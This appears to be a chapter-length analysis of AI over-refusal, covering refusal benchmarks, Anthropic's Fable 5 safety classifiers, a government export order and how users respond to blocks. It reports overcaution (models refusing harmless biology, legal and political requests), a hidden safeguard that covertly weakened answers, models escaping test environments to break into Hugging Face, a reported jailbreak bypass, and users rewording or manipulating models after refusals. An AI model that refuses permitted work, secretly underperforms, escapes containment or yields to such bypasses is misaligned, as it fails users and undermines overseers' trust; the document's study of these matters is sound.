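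Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic ran into this problem in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model, for example into helping to plan a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful of two answers. A preference model trained mainly on one kind of judgement did much worse than chance on the other, meaning that the answer that was better by one standard was usually worse by the other. Training on both kinds produced an assistant that was still very helpful and much less harmful than one trained for helpfulness alone.

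The assistant still refused too much. Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reported that it often wouldn't answer controversial questions, and that once someone had asked it something objectionable, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The paper attributed this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies to harmful requests.

Those rewards were reasonable for harmful requests, since an evasive reply to a would-be bank robber does no damage, but the habit spread to questions that were only controversial. The researchers who ran the training gave this explanation, but they didn't test it by changing only the crowdworkers' behaviour. They later told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which made the harmlessness-trained assistant's lead in harmlessness over the purely helpful one smaller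 than it would otherwise have been.

### Reacting to a word

Someone who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a computer program. A model that refuses has reacted to the word "kill". Its threshold for refusing may be sensible, but its estimate of the risk is far too high.

Training data can easily teach a model to refuse harmless requests. When crowdworkers try to provoke a model, most of their requests about killing are harmful. Suppose 90% of the training requests with the word "kill" are harmful, but only 0.1% of those from real users are. A model that has learnt to rely on the word will overestimate the danger of real users' requests 900-fold, so at any reasonable threshold it will refuse a programmer who asks how to kill a process.

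Researchers have built several sets of harmless prompts to test for mistaken refusals. XSTest, from 2024, has 250 handwritten prompts, including a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. OR-Bench followed with 80,000 machine-written ones. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) cites an OR-Bench result for 32 models, in which safety scores and over-refusal had a rank correlation of 0.89. Models that refused more of the harmful requests generally refused more of the harmless ones too. We would expect this if the models were about equally good at telling the two apart and differed mainly in their thresholds for refusing.

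Newer models did fairly well on these tests, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a harder one, *FalseReject*. One AI model wrote prompts meant to look dangerous but be harmless, and another judged whether they were safe. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test group refused it. Human annotators then picked out prompts that seemed sensitive but that a model could safely answer in the right context, which left about 1,100 for the test. A fixed group of models refused an average of 12.1% of the prompts in XSTest, 6.2% in OR-Bench and 40.5% in FalseReject. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with fewer than half of the FalseReject test prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5%.

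Every prompt behind the 40.5% figure had already made some model refuse, so the figure doesn't measure how often models turn away ordinary users. Models rarely refuse blander material. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social and political topics and found refusal rates of 1.2% to 3.9%. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. But the researchers also found changes that OpenAI hadn't announced, such as GPT-5 starting to refuse passages about medication abortion in September 2025.

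A model can also refuse more often when it is given information that makes a request look more legitimate. Some lawyers run small models on their own computers to keep case files confidential. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested four such models on 1,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts about matters such as violence and crime, with and without an opening line in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or legal counsel at a national supreme court. These claims increased refusals by a factor of 2 to 20 in three of the models. The fourth, Qwen 3, hardly ever refused in either case.

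The researchers also asked the models to extract information from 1,652 paragraphs of real Swiss criminal judgments. Llama 3.1 refused 69.0% of the English versions when the user claimed to work for a supreme court, compared with 18.8% without that claim. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost none in either case, so not all small models have this problem.

A lawyer is more likely than most people to have a good reason to ask about a violent crime, so the claim should, if anything, lower the estimated risk. Two of the models refused less often after an opening line that openly told them to ignore their restrictions than after the polite legal one. The models may have learnt to refuse after such claims because people pretend to be lawyers to trick them, but that is hard to reconcile with this result. Kucherenko and colleagues don't know the cause.

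### Why a refusal rate can mislead

AI developers often announce that a new model refuses fewer harmless requests, but there was no common test of this for scientific work. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) was an attempt to provide one for biology. It has 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ in little except the protein. In one task, the user wants to design a molecule that binds tightly to a target. In the benign version, the target is an ordinary human protein with no biosecurity warning; in the borderline version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium; and in the "dual-use" version, a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents.

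In May 2026, they gave each prompt five times to each of 19 models, and other AI models judged the replies. The table shows how often seven of the models refused outright or dodged the task.

| Model | Benign | Dual-use | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
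| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Kimi had the highest overall refusal rate, but it refused to work on human proteins almost as often as on toxins, so its refusals are very weak evidence of danger. Weidener and colleagues therefore subtract each model's refusal rate on benign requests from its rate on dual-use requests. Grok has the largest gap, at 79 percentage points, although it ranked only seventh by overall refusals. Kimi's gap is 4 points. Claude's fell from 67 points to 23 between versions 4.6 and 4.7, because the newer version refused many more benign requests and could not refuse more dual-use requests than the older one, which already refused them all.

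One weakness of the subtraction is that it treats the two errors as equally bad. Suppose each model receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous, and refuses at the rates in the table. Claude Opus 4.6 would stop all 100 dangerous requests and about 3,300 harmless ones. Grok would let through about 18 dangerous requests and stop about 300 harmless ones. Claude would be the better gatekeeper only if a miss were more than about 160 times as bad as a wrongful block. A miss might well be that bad if the request were for help with a biological weapon. But this argument cannot defend the change from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, which brought more wrongful blocks and no fewer misses on these prompts.

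Refusals depended on the task as well as the protein. When the target was a harmless human protein, the four Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict a structure but 84% of requests to design an enzyme. This suggests the models weren't reacting only to alarming names, although the researchers can't rule out that particular words in the enzyme prompts caused the difference.

### Unjust rules and political criticism

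A request can also involve real rule-breaking and still deserve help. Pattison and colleagues tested whether models distinguish between good rules and bad ones. They had an AI model write 1,290 requests for help in getting round a rule, such as one from a journalist working under an authoritarian censor. Most of the requests involved rules that were unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or imposed by someone with no right to do so, or rules to which the user had a good reason for an exception. An automated check removed any case in which a reasonable person wouldn't see the problem immediately. The other requests were about fair rules and served as a control.

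Across 18 model configurations, the models refused or deflected 75.4% of the requests about rules that didn't deserve obedience. A deflection might offer sympathy or suggest a lawyer, but it didn't help the user do what they had asked about. The models helped with 4.2% of the control requests, which involved fair rules, so they did make some distinction. Grok 4 helped with the largest share of requests about bad rules, 58.0%, but it also helped people evade fair rules a third of the time. The GPT-5.4 models helped with 8% to 11% of the requests about bad rules.

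More than half of these requests called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to get past a security system. That explains some of the refusals, but models also refused 59.6% of the requests that didn't call for such knowledge. In more than half of all refusals, the model discussed whether the rule was fair and then declined anyway. This fits the reward explanation better than the surface-cue one, because the model had noticed the fact that should have changed its answer. But the AI judge credited models with such discussion more readily than human reviewers did, so the true share is probably lower.

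The test also treats the landlord's discrimination as fact, whereas a real model has only the tenant's word for it. Suggesting a lawyer may be good advice in that position, but the test counts it as a failure to help.

Political criticism is a simpler case, because the user isn't asking for help to break a rule where they live. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content, tested ten models in March 2026. It asked each model for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. The Board considers such criticism harmless because international human rights law protects it. The models refused 14% of the requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, where people can criticise their leaders without being punished. They refused 34% of those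 about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which enforce laws against such criticism.

The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where none of those laws apply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, and said in one reply that it couldn't make such a flyer about any political leader. It made all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Grok 4 Fast never refused a flyer or a limerick. When the researchers asked for yes-or-no opinions of leaders, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of countries.

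Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four free countries. The risk that a flyer could put a protester in prison might be a reason to refuse requests about Saudi Arabia, but it doesn't explain the refusals about Taiwan, where criticising the government is safe. The model may have learnt to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject, much as another model might treat "kill" as a dangerous word. The Board's test looked only at the models' replies, so it can't show where in their development the difference arose.

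### Who decides that a request is harmless

All these tests need somebody to label the requests, and reasonable people will disagree about borderline ones. In an example OpenAI has used, a shopkeeper asks about common shoplifting methods to look out for. A shoplifter could type exactly the same words. Whether the request is harmless depends on who sent it, but people must label it from the words alone.

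FalseReject's annotators chose prompts that were safe to answer "within an appropriate context", but the model often doesn't have that context. Zhang and colleagues argue that it should then answer the innocent reading of the question and explain the risk in the harmful one. A count of refusals is a poor measure of such answers. DeepSeek-R1's score on their test rises from 87.5% to 99.7% if cautious partial answers count as successes.

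The label can even reverse a model's ranking. The dual-use prompts in RefusalBench describe legitimate research. For example, a scientist looking for an antidote might well want a molecule that binds to a toxin. So Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that explicitly asked for something more harmful and gave no medical or defensive purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96% of these, but only 17% of the dual-use prompts. That makes it one of the best models in the test if models should help with the dual-use prompts, but too permissive if they should refuse them. The Claude models refused every dual-use prompt, so if models should help with these, the Claude models are over-blocking on a large scale.

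None of these tests measures what share of the people who send a given request mean harm, or how much an answer would add to what they could find elsewhere. Their results are therefore most convincing where hardly anyone would dispute the label, as with a limerick about a president or a routine task on a human protein.

### Is it fear of blame?

The reward table shows how a developer's priorities can get into a model, but not why the developer has them. If companies mainly fear embarrassment, we would expect them to be stricter on their public chat websites, where anyone can screenshot a shocking answer, than on the programming interfaces (APIs) they sell to software developers.

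For *Dual Standards* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 100 sensitive statements and questions to Gemini and ChatGPT in October 2025, through both the website and the API. They then looked at which reply in each pair was more "moderated", meaning more restricted or filtered. GPT-4o, one of the judges, rated the website stricter in 18 of the 100 pairs for each company, and the API stricter in 9 pairs for Gemini and 13 for ChatGPT. The researchers suggest that companies filter their websites more heavily to protect their reputations.

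The evidence for this is weak. Two of the researchers also judged the replies. For Gemini, they found the website stricter in 6 pairs and the API stricter in 4. For ChatGPT, the counts were 3 and 1, so the net difference for each company was two pairs in a hundred. The human and AI judges agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. Ratings from a separate program, which scored each reply on its own, showed Gemini's API as more restricted than its website, the opposite of the main result. The study also had no harmless requests for comparison, and one of its questions was about how to kill the leader of the user's country, where a stricter reply isn't over-refusal.

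Even a large difference would have other possible explanations. Children use chat websites, and businesses that use an API can add their own safeguards. The two routes may also have different hidden instructions or settings. Gemini's replies were 34% longer through the API, while ChatGPT's were 98% longer on the website, so the companies had evidently set up the two routes differently in ways unrelated to caution.

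The differences between companies are much larger, which makes it hard to attribute over-refusal mainly to fear of American courts. Amazon and Anthropic are both American, yet on the benign prompts in RefusalBench, Amazon's Nova Pro refused nothing and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. Weidener and colleagues also found no clear difference between American and Asian developers, though with so few companies they could have missed a moderate one. Companies facing similar legal risks have evidently made very different choices, perhaps because they disagree about how dangerous biology questions are or differ in how many customers they are willing to annoy.

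Some of those choices may have little to do with training. On the 15 openly harmful prompts, every refusal from a Claude model came back marked as filtered content, which suggests that a separate filter blocked the request rather than the model itself. On the main test, the stated reason for 99.8% of Claude's refusals was that the request broke a safety policy. A researcher can't easily tell whether the model or a filter stopped a request, but the developer can loosen a filter without retraining the model.

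## Safety classifiers in front of a frontier model: Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Anthropic sells one AI model under two names, which makes the effect of its safety classifiers unusually easy to see. Claude Fable 5 is available to the general public with classifiers between the model and the user, while Claude Mythos 5 is available only to approved organisations and has some of those classifiers switched off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model itself very rarely refused harmless requests in tests on subjects such as users' wellbeing and political bias. The blocks that annoyed Fable's users in 2026 came mainly from the classifiers.

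### From request to fallback

Anthropic writes rules for what each classifier should block and allow, and turns those rules into training examples. The classifiers check both the user's requests and Fable's replies. Fable launched on 9 June 2026 with new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the mass collection of a model's answers to train a rival model.

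When a classifier fires, Fable stops and a less capable model takes over the request. At launch, that model was Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own apps the switch is automatic, and users see a notice naming the model that answered. Businesses that use Fable through the API get no replacement by default. They receive a reason for the refusal and have to send the request to another model themselves or turn on automatic fallback.

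A fallback to Opus changes both of the harms that set the blocking threshold. When a miss did 1,000 units of harm and a wrongful block did 10, the threshold was about 1%. If Opus serves harmless users nearly as well as Fable, a wrongful block might do only 2 units of harm, and the threshold drops to 0.2%. But Opus also answers harmful users. If it can give them 90% of the help Fable could, blocking Fable prevents only 100 units of harm, and the threshold rises to about 2%. A fallback therefore justifies a wide filter only where Fable is much more dangerous than the model that replaces it.

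### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes three bands of security requests: plainly harmless, ambiguous, and plainly harmful. Looking for weaknesses in a program is ambiguous because defenders and attackers both do it. Building a chain of exploits, the pieces of code that use such weaknesses to break in, is plainly harmful. The classifiers block the harmful and ambiguous bands, and also a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic gave Fable a much larger margin than any of its earlier models.

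The margin catches harmful requests that look a little safer than they are. It also limits the harm from jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour close to the boundary, and if the margin is wide, that behaviour is probably harmless. The margin is little help against a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole range of dangerous behaviour. Outsiders invited by Anthropic spent over 1,000 hours looking for one before launch and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

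Anthropic had some evidence that failing to block a dangerous biology request could be very harmful. It paired six biologists with AI experts and gave each team Mythos 5 and 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Expert graders estimated that without AI the plans would have taken 72.5 working days on average. Six teams are too few to measure much, and they only planned a defence. Still, the result makes it plausible that AI could give similar help to a weapons programme short of specialists.

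That is a reason to keep Fable away from weapons designers, but it hardly justifies stopping Fable from explaining a blood test. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at launch because it did not yet have a classifier that could reliably tell dangerous questions from harmless ones. Anthropic argues that waiting for one would have delayed Fable for everybody by weeks or months.

For most users this argument is sound. If Anthropic had waited, a biologist would have used Opus 4.8 for everything. With the wide filter, the same biologist could use Opus 4.8 for biology and Fable for the rest, so hardly anyone was worse off than under a delay. But the argument is only about access. Nobody can misuse an unreleased model, so an early release adds harmful uses that the filter misses as well as helpful ones. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to hurry. It had confidentially filed paperwork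 for a stock market listing just over a week earlier, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). The argument also weakens with time, because it justifies a crude filter only until a better one is feasible.

### A safeguard that users could not see

When one of Fable's safeguards detected work on frontier AI development, such as the infrastructure for training large models, Fable deliberately gave a weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this safeguard in a paragraph of its 319-page system card and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

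Researchers found the paragraph within hours. According to Goldman, Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, imagined the model helping with Alzheimer's disease while "becoming a bit dumb" about the AI part. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was using its best model for AI research while sabotaging everyone else's. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. Howard's objection still matters because a company that gives its rivals worse help may gain from the block, beyond merely avoiding a penalty for it.

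By 11 June Anthropic had apologised and promised that these requests would fall back openly to Opus 4.8, like the others. Its explanation, quoted by Willison (2026), describes a real trade-off. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. The classifier then has to cover the rewordings too, along with harmless requests that resemble them. A hidden safeguard gives attackers no such signal, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and expected very few wrongful blocks. When it made the safeguard visible, it warned that wrongful blocks might increase while it refined the classifiers.

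Even so, the visible version is probably better for users. A programmer who sees a fallback notice can try another model, while one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it, fail, and blame their own code. If a hidden block wastes an eight-hour day and a visible one ten minutes, users are better off with the visible version unless it causes more than 48 times as many wrongful blocks. Users also can't complain about blocks they don't notice, so Anthropic would have had trouble finding its mistakes, and nobody outside the company could have checked that they were rare. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusal.

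### The bypass and the export order

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learnt of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic, which had an interest in finding the bypass minor, examined the report and concluded that the researchers had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. In its tests, weaker models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

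Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the new classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

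This classifier looks rather odd because the requests it blocks fall back to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. If Opus does what the user wanted, the block has prevented nothing. The best defence is that a user who gets Fable to find vulnerabilities may then ask for exploits, on which Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8, so it may be worth stopping the user early.

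Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily people can find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first measure. An agreed scale could help governments respond to a jailbreak in proportion to the harm it could do, and give developers less reason to treat every jailbreak as a disaster.

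### The filters loosen

On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. It had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe the permitted harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable could then answer most everyday questions about lab results and symptoms. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, now to the newer Opus 5, so professional biologists gained much less than patients and students.

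In September, Fable 5.1 brought a similar change for security. The table shows what Anthropic published about each type of error as the safeguards changed.

| Date | Change | Misses | Wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of outside testing | Fallbacks of all kinds in under 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | New security classifier | Over 99% of attempts with one technique blocked | More in routine coding, with no figure |
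| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | No figure | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Fable 5.1 | No critical-severity jailbreak found | About 60% fewer security interventions per coding session |

The missing figure for August matters because a filter can block less by becoming more accurate or by becoming more lenient. Suppose a filter stops 1,000 biology requests a day, 10 of them harmful, and a new version stops 150. If the new version is more accurate, all 10 harmful requests may be among the 150. If Anthropic had only raised the threshold for blocking, five harmful requests might now get through. Either way, the company could announce an 85% cut in blocked requests. In the lenient case, the filter would let through 169 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one, which would not be worth it if a harmful one could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic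 checked that the new classifier would still "generally" fire on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no miss rate. Its account of careful retraining suggests that accuracy did improve, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

The September figure needs care for a different reason. *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives in one place and about 60% fewer interventions per session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in another. Part of the fall came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though it still may not write exploits for them. So by September Anthropic allowed most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get less than three months earlier. Perhaps the June rule was too strict, or perhaps the company's classifiers had become good enough at telling the search for a weakness from an attack on it.

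Anthropic has also used "false positive" in different ways. In June, it counted blocks in the safety margin as false positives. In its summary of the Fable 5.1 safeguards, it counts only blocks of uses that the classifier is not meant to block, which leaves out harmless requests blocked on purpose. The company gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model was more capable. Under the newer definition, a company could widen its margin, block more harmless requests and still report fewer false positives. The number of interventions per session is the more useful measure because it includes every block.

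### What users lost

Blocks were rare for most people, but the launch figure of under 5% of sessions could still include every session in some fields. If 45 sessions in 1,000 are about biology or security and the classifiers stop something in all of them, the average is only 4.5%, yet every biologist and security analyst gets a fallback every time. Patro found roughly this with his gene-analysis program. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that in his first tests Fable had sent even routine incident-response and forensic work to Opus 4.8.

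Security teams have the most to lose from a block during an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped during testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff needed a model to read large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code so they could reconstruct the attack. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial providers' safeguards blocked these requests because the safeguards could not distinguish someone responding to an attack from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Opus also refused much of the work, so falling back from Fable to Opus would not have solved the problem.

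Talos, the security research group at the technology company Cisco, calls this loss the "safety penalty". It falls on defenders, because attackers can avoid it by choosing models that don't refuse. Talos believes that having to change models delayed Hugging Face's response. The delay can't have been very long, because Hugging Face reported that AI let it do in hours what would usually take days. But running such models is Hugging Face's business, and Talos points out that most organisations couldn't have switched so easily. Talos advises security teams to record how often their models refuse, which would at least give them a measure of the penalty.

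Safeguards also make it harder to measure what a model can do. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate a computer, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where the safeguards intervened. Fable 5 also scored zero on such tasks in AutomationBench, a test of office work. On Anthropic's other benchmarks, an Opus model finished the interrupted tasks, so Fable's scores partly reflect Opus's performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%.

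An evaluator who has only Fable can't easily tell whether a low score comes from the model or from its filters. On security tests, Fable 5 performs about as well as the Opus model that takes over, so outsiders without approved access can't measure the dangerous abilities that are supposed to justify the filters.

### Penalties and complaints

The export order looks like the sort of penalty that distorts a gatekeeper's judgement. Anthropic had to withdraw its two best models for 19 days over a bypass that, according to Anthropic's own tests, gave people nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. It responded with a classifier that it knew would block more harmless coding. If a government can close a product over a small miss, the developer has to treat even small misses as serious, which harms innocent programmers too.

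However, the order can explain only the tighter security classifier of 1 July, not the launch settings. Anthropic chose its largest safety margin and blocked almost all biology at launch, before anyone had penalised it over Fable, and Amazon's report had nothing to do with biology. Without a figure for the extra wrongful blocks, nobody outside Anthropic can say how sharply that security classifier's threshold moved.

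There is also plenty of evidence that wrongful blocks hurt Anthropic. Anthropic ended the hidden safeguard in about two days after complaints. Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined the company, publicly called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Perla profits when customers switch to other models, but he is also well placed to notice when they do.

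In July, a month after the government shut Fable down for letting too much through, White House adviser David Sacks complained that American models blocked too much. He wrote that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do.

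It is harder to show that any of this caused the cuts of August and September. Anthropic had promised at launch to reduce wrongful blocks, and might have done so as quickly if nobody had complained. The order in which it loosened the filters doesn't show the cause either. It began with everyday health questions, which probably matter to more customers than virology does. They are also among the least dangerous biology requests, so a gatekeeper that wanted only to minimise total harm would have begun there too.

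The pressure to block more worked much faster than the pressure to block less. The export order took effect at once, and Anthropic had a stricter classifier running within 19 days. The looser biology filter took 59 days from launch, and the looser security rules took about 12 weeks. Some of the difference is technical, since it is easier to make a classifier block more than to make it more accurate. Meanwhile, harmless users had to put up with the extra blocks. Anthropic's veto was never free, because wrongful blocks also harmed the company, but they did so gradually and uncertainly, whereas one miss could close the whole service overnight.

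When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, it kept strong security and biology safeguards for the public and had recently expanded verified access for professionals, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Three weeks later, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. In June it had chosen a crude filter over such a delay. The pause keeps the next model from everyone in the general public, including harmless users, and Anthropic forgoes the revenue they would have brought in.

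## What people do after a block

When commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face investigate an attack, its staff switched to one that would. Switching is one of five things people commonly do after a block, apart from complaining.

| Response | Example | What reaches the gatekeeper | Evasion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up | Doctors drop a study after adding up the paperwork | Nothing more | No |
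| Retrying or rewording | A chatbot user asks again and explains why | Another request | Only if the new wording disguises the request |
| Leaving for another provider | A customer who has lost a bank account turns to a money transmitter | Nothing more | Yes |
| Working round the gate | An internet user reaches a blocked site by way of a computer abroad | Little or nothing | Yes |
| Concealing | A researcher leaves a question out of an ethics application | A request that looks fine | Yes |

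Giving up and leaving look the same to the gatekeeper, because either way the person stops asking. Concealment is even harder to count, because the gatekeeper records a successful attempt as an ordinary approval. A gatekeeper that studies only its own records will therefore mostly learn about people who retry.

Retrying a blocked request can be honest. A toxicologist who asks again and explains what the answer is for gives the gatekeeper better information. Someone who pretends to be a toxicologist is hiding who they are, even though the two messages might be identical.

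### After a chatbot refuses

Chatbot users generally write back less often after a refusal than after an answer. Refusals may not be the cause, because people who send risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever reply they get. A company could test this by refusing some users at random and answering the rest, but it would then have to answer requests it thinks are dangerous.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found a way round this problem. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so a model may refuse a request from one user and answer the same request from another. For requests like these, chance has already run the experiment. Kireyev looked for them in two large public collections of real conversations, covering 15 models, and compared users in four steps:

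1. An AI judge marked whether the model's first reply was a refusal.
2. Other programs turned each request into a list of numbers representing its content, and scored how risky it looked. Kireyev kept only requests with at least a slight sign of risk, since that is where refusals happen.
3. Statistical models compared refused requests with similar ones that the same model had answered. As a check, Kireyev also paired near-identical requests directly.
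4. The outcome was whether the user sent another message.

In one case, users asked a version of GPT-4 for the synopsis of a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The identical request appears in ten conversations. The model refused nine times and complied once.

Kireyev analysed each model separately on each set of conversations, and had enough data for a precise estimate in 13 cases. In seven of them, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The adjustment for content changed some estimates a lot. Users refused by a model called Koala were 21 points less likely to continue than its other users, but only about 3 points less likely after the adjustment, a difference that could be due to chance.

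The drop in the share of users who wrote again after a refusal was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, at 17.4 percentage points. It was 13.4 points for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version. Users may have got used to refusals, or the newer models may have refused more tactfully, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the differences between versions could also be chance. The 13.4-point drop is substantial because only about 36% to 41% of users wrote again when the November version answered them.

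The drop after a refusal also depends on who is asking. After a refusal from GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points among WildChat's general users but only 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky requests. Both groups used the same version of the model on the same site. Perhaps people who send a lot of risky requests expect some refusals and don't take the first one as final.

Kireyev then had an AI model classify 3,046 messages that users sent after a refusal. Of those that contained any text, 58% retried or reworded the refused request. Another 20% tried to get past the model's safeguards with tactics such as manipulation or threats, compared with 6.5% of messages sent after an answer. So if 25 of 100 refused users write again, about 20 of them still want what they were refused, and a company would be wrong to count all 25 as satisfied.

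Counting how often users write again after a refusal can be misleading. GPT-3.5 users appeared 8.2 points more likely to write again after a refusal, with a margin of error from −5.9 to +22.2 points. That difference came largely from the same people repeatedly trying the same thing. When Kireyev compared only requests from different users, it shrank to 1.9 points.

The study measures whether users stay in the conversation, but not what those who leave do next. They may give up, open a rival chatbot or find the answer in a book. The study also doesn't separate harmless requests from harmful ones. If someone who wants to hurt people gives up after a refusal, the refusal has worked, but the study counts this as a loss, just as it does when a novelist leaves in annoyance.

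There are other reasons not to apply the figures directly to today's products. The conversations date from 2023 to mid-2025 and come from research sites popular with enthusiasts and testers, who probably enjoy testing a model's limits more than most people do. Kireyev's method also depends on chance, so it works poorly for models that refuse very predictably. Llama 2, one of the strictest, refused 68% of the risky requests, which left too few answered ones for a precise comparison.

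### Using a stricter model anyway

*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) found that proprietary models, which companies keep under their own control, refuse more than open-source ones but still have larger market shares because their answers are better. The paper used votes from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their request and vote for the better one, to model how people choose between AI systems based on answer quality and the chance of a refusal.

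Users may stay with a model that refuses some of their requests if its other answers are better. Suppose an answer from a strict model is worth 10 to the user and one from a lenient model is worth 7, but the strict model refuses every risky request, and a refusal is worth 0. If 5% of a user's requests are risky, they get an average of 9.5 per request from the strict model and 7 from the lenient one, so they will stay with the strict model. The lenient model is better only for users whose requests are risky more than 30% of the time.

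A user can also keep both models, sending ordinary requests to the strict one and risky requests to the lenient one. This fits Kireyev and Vitorino's finding that lower-quality open-source models compete effectively for risky requests. They estimate that forcing all models to follow the same refusal policy could give proprietary models an even larger share, since open-source models would lose their main attraction.

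In about 50,000 earlier votes from the same site, then called Chatbot Arena, Kireyev found that refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's chance of winning a comparison from 36% to 8%. Voters minded refusals less when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, or when the refusal was detailed and fitted the request.

Leaving a service takes more effort than voting, because it may mean cancelling a subscription and moving files. A developer could therefore annoy its users quite often before many of them left. A large market share shows that customers tolerate the refusals, but it doesn't show that the refusals are justified. A company with a much better model can wrongly block more requests than its rivals can before customers leave.

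### When a website disappears

Working round a block usually takes some effort to set up and then very little. Let K be the one-off cost of learning how, k the extra cost of each use, v the value of each use and n the number of uses a person expects. Evading the block is worthwhile if:

n × (v − k) > K

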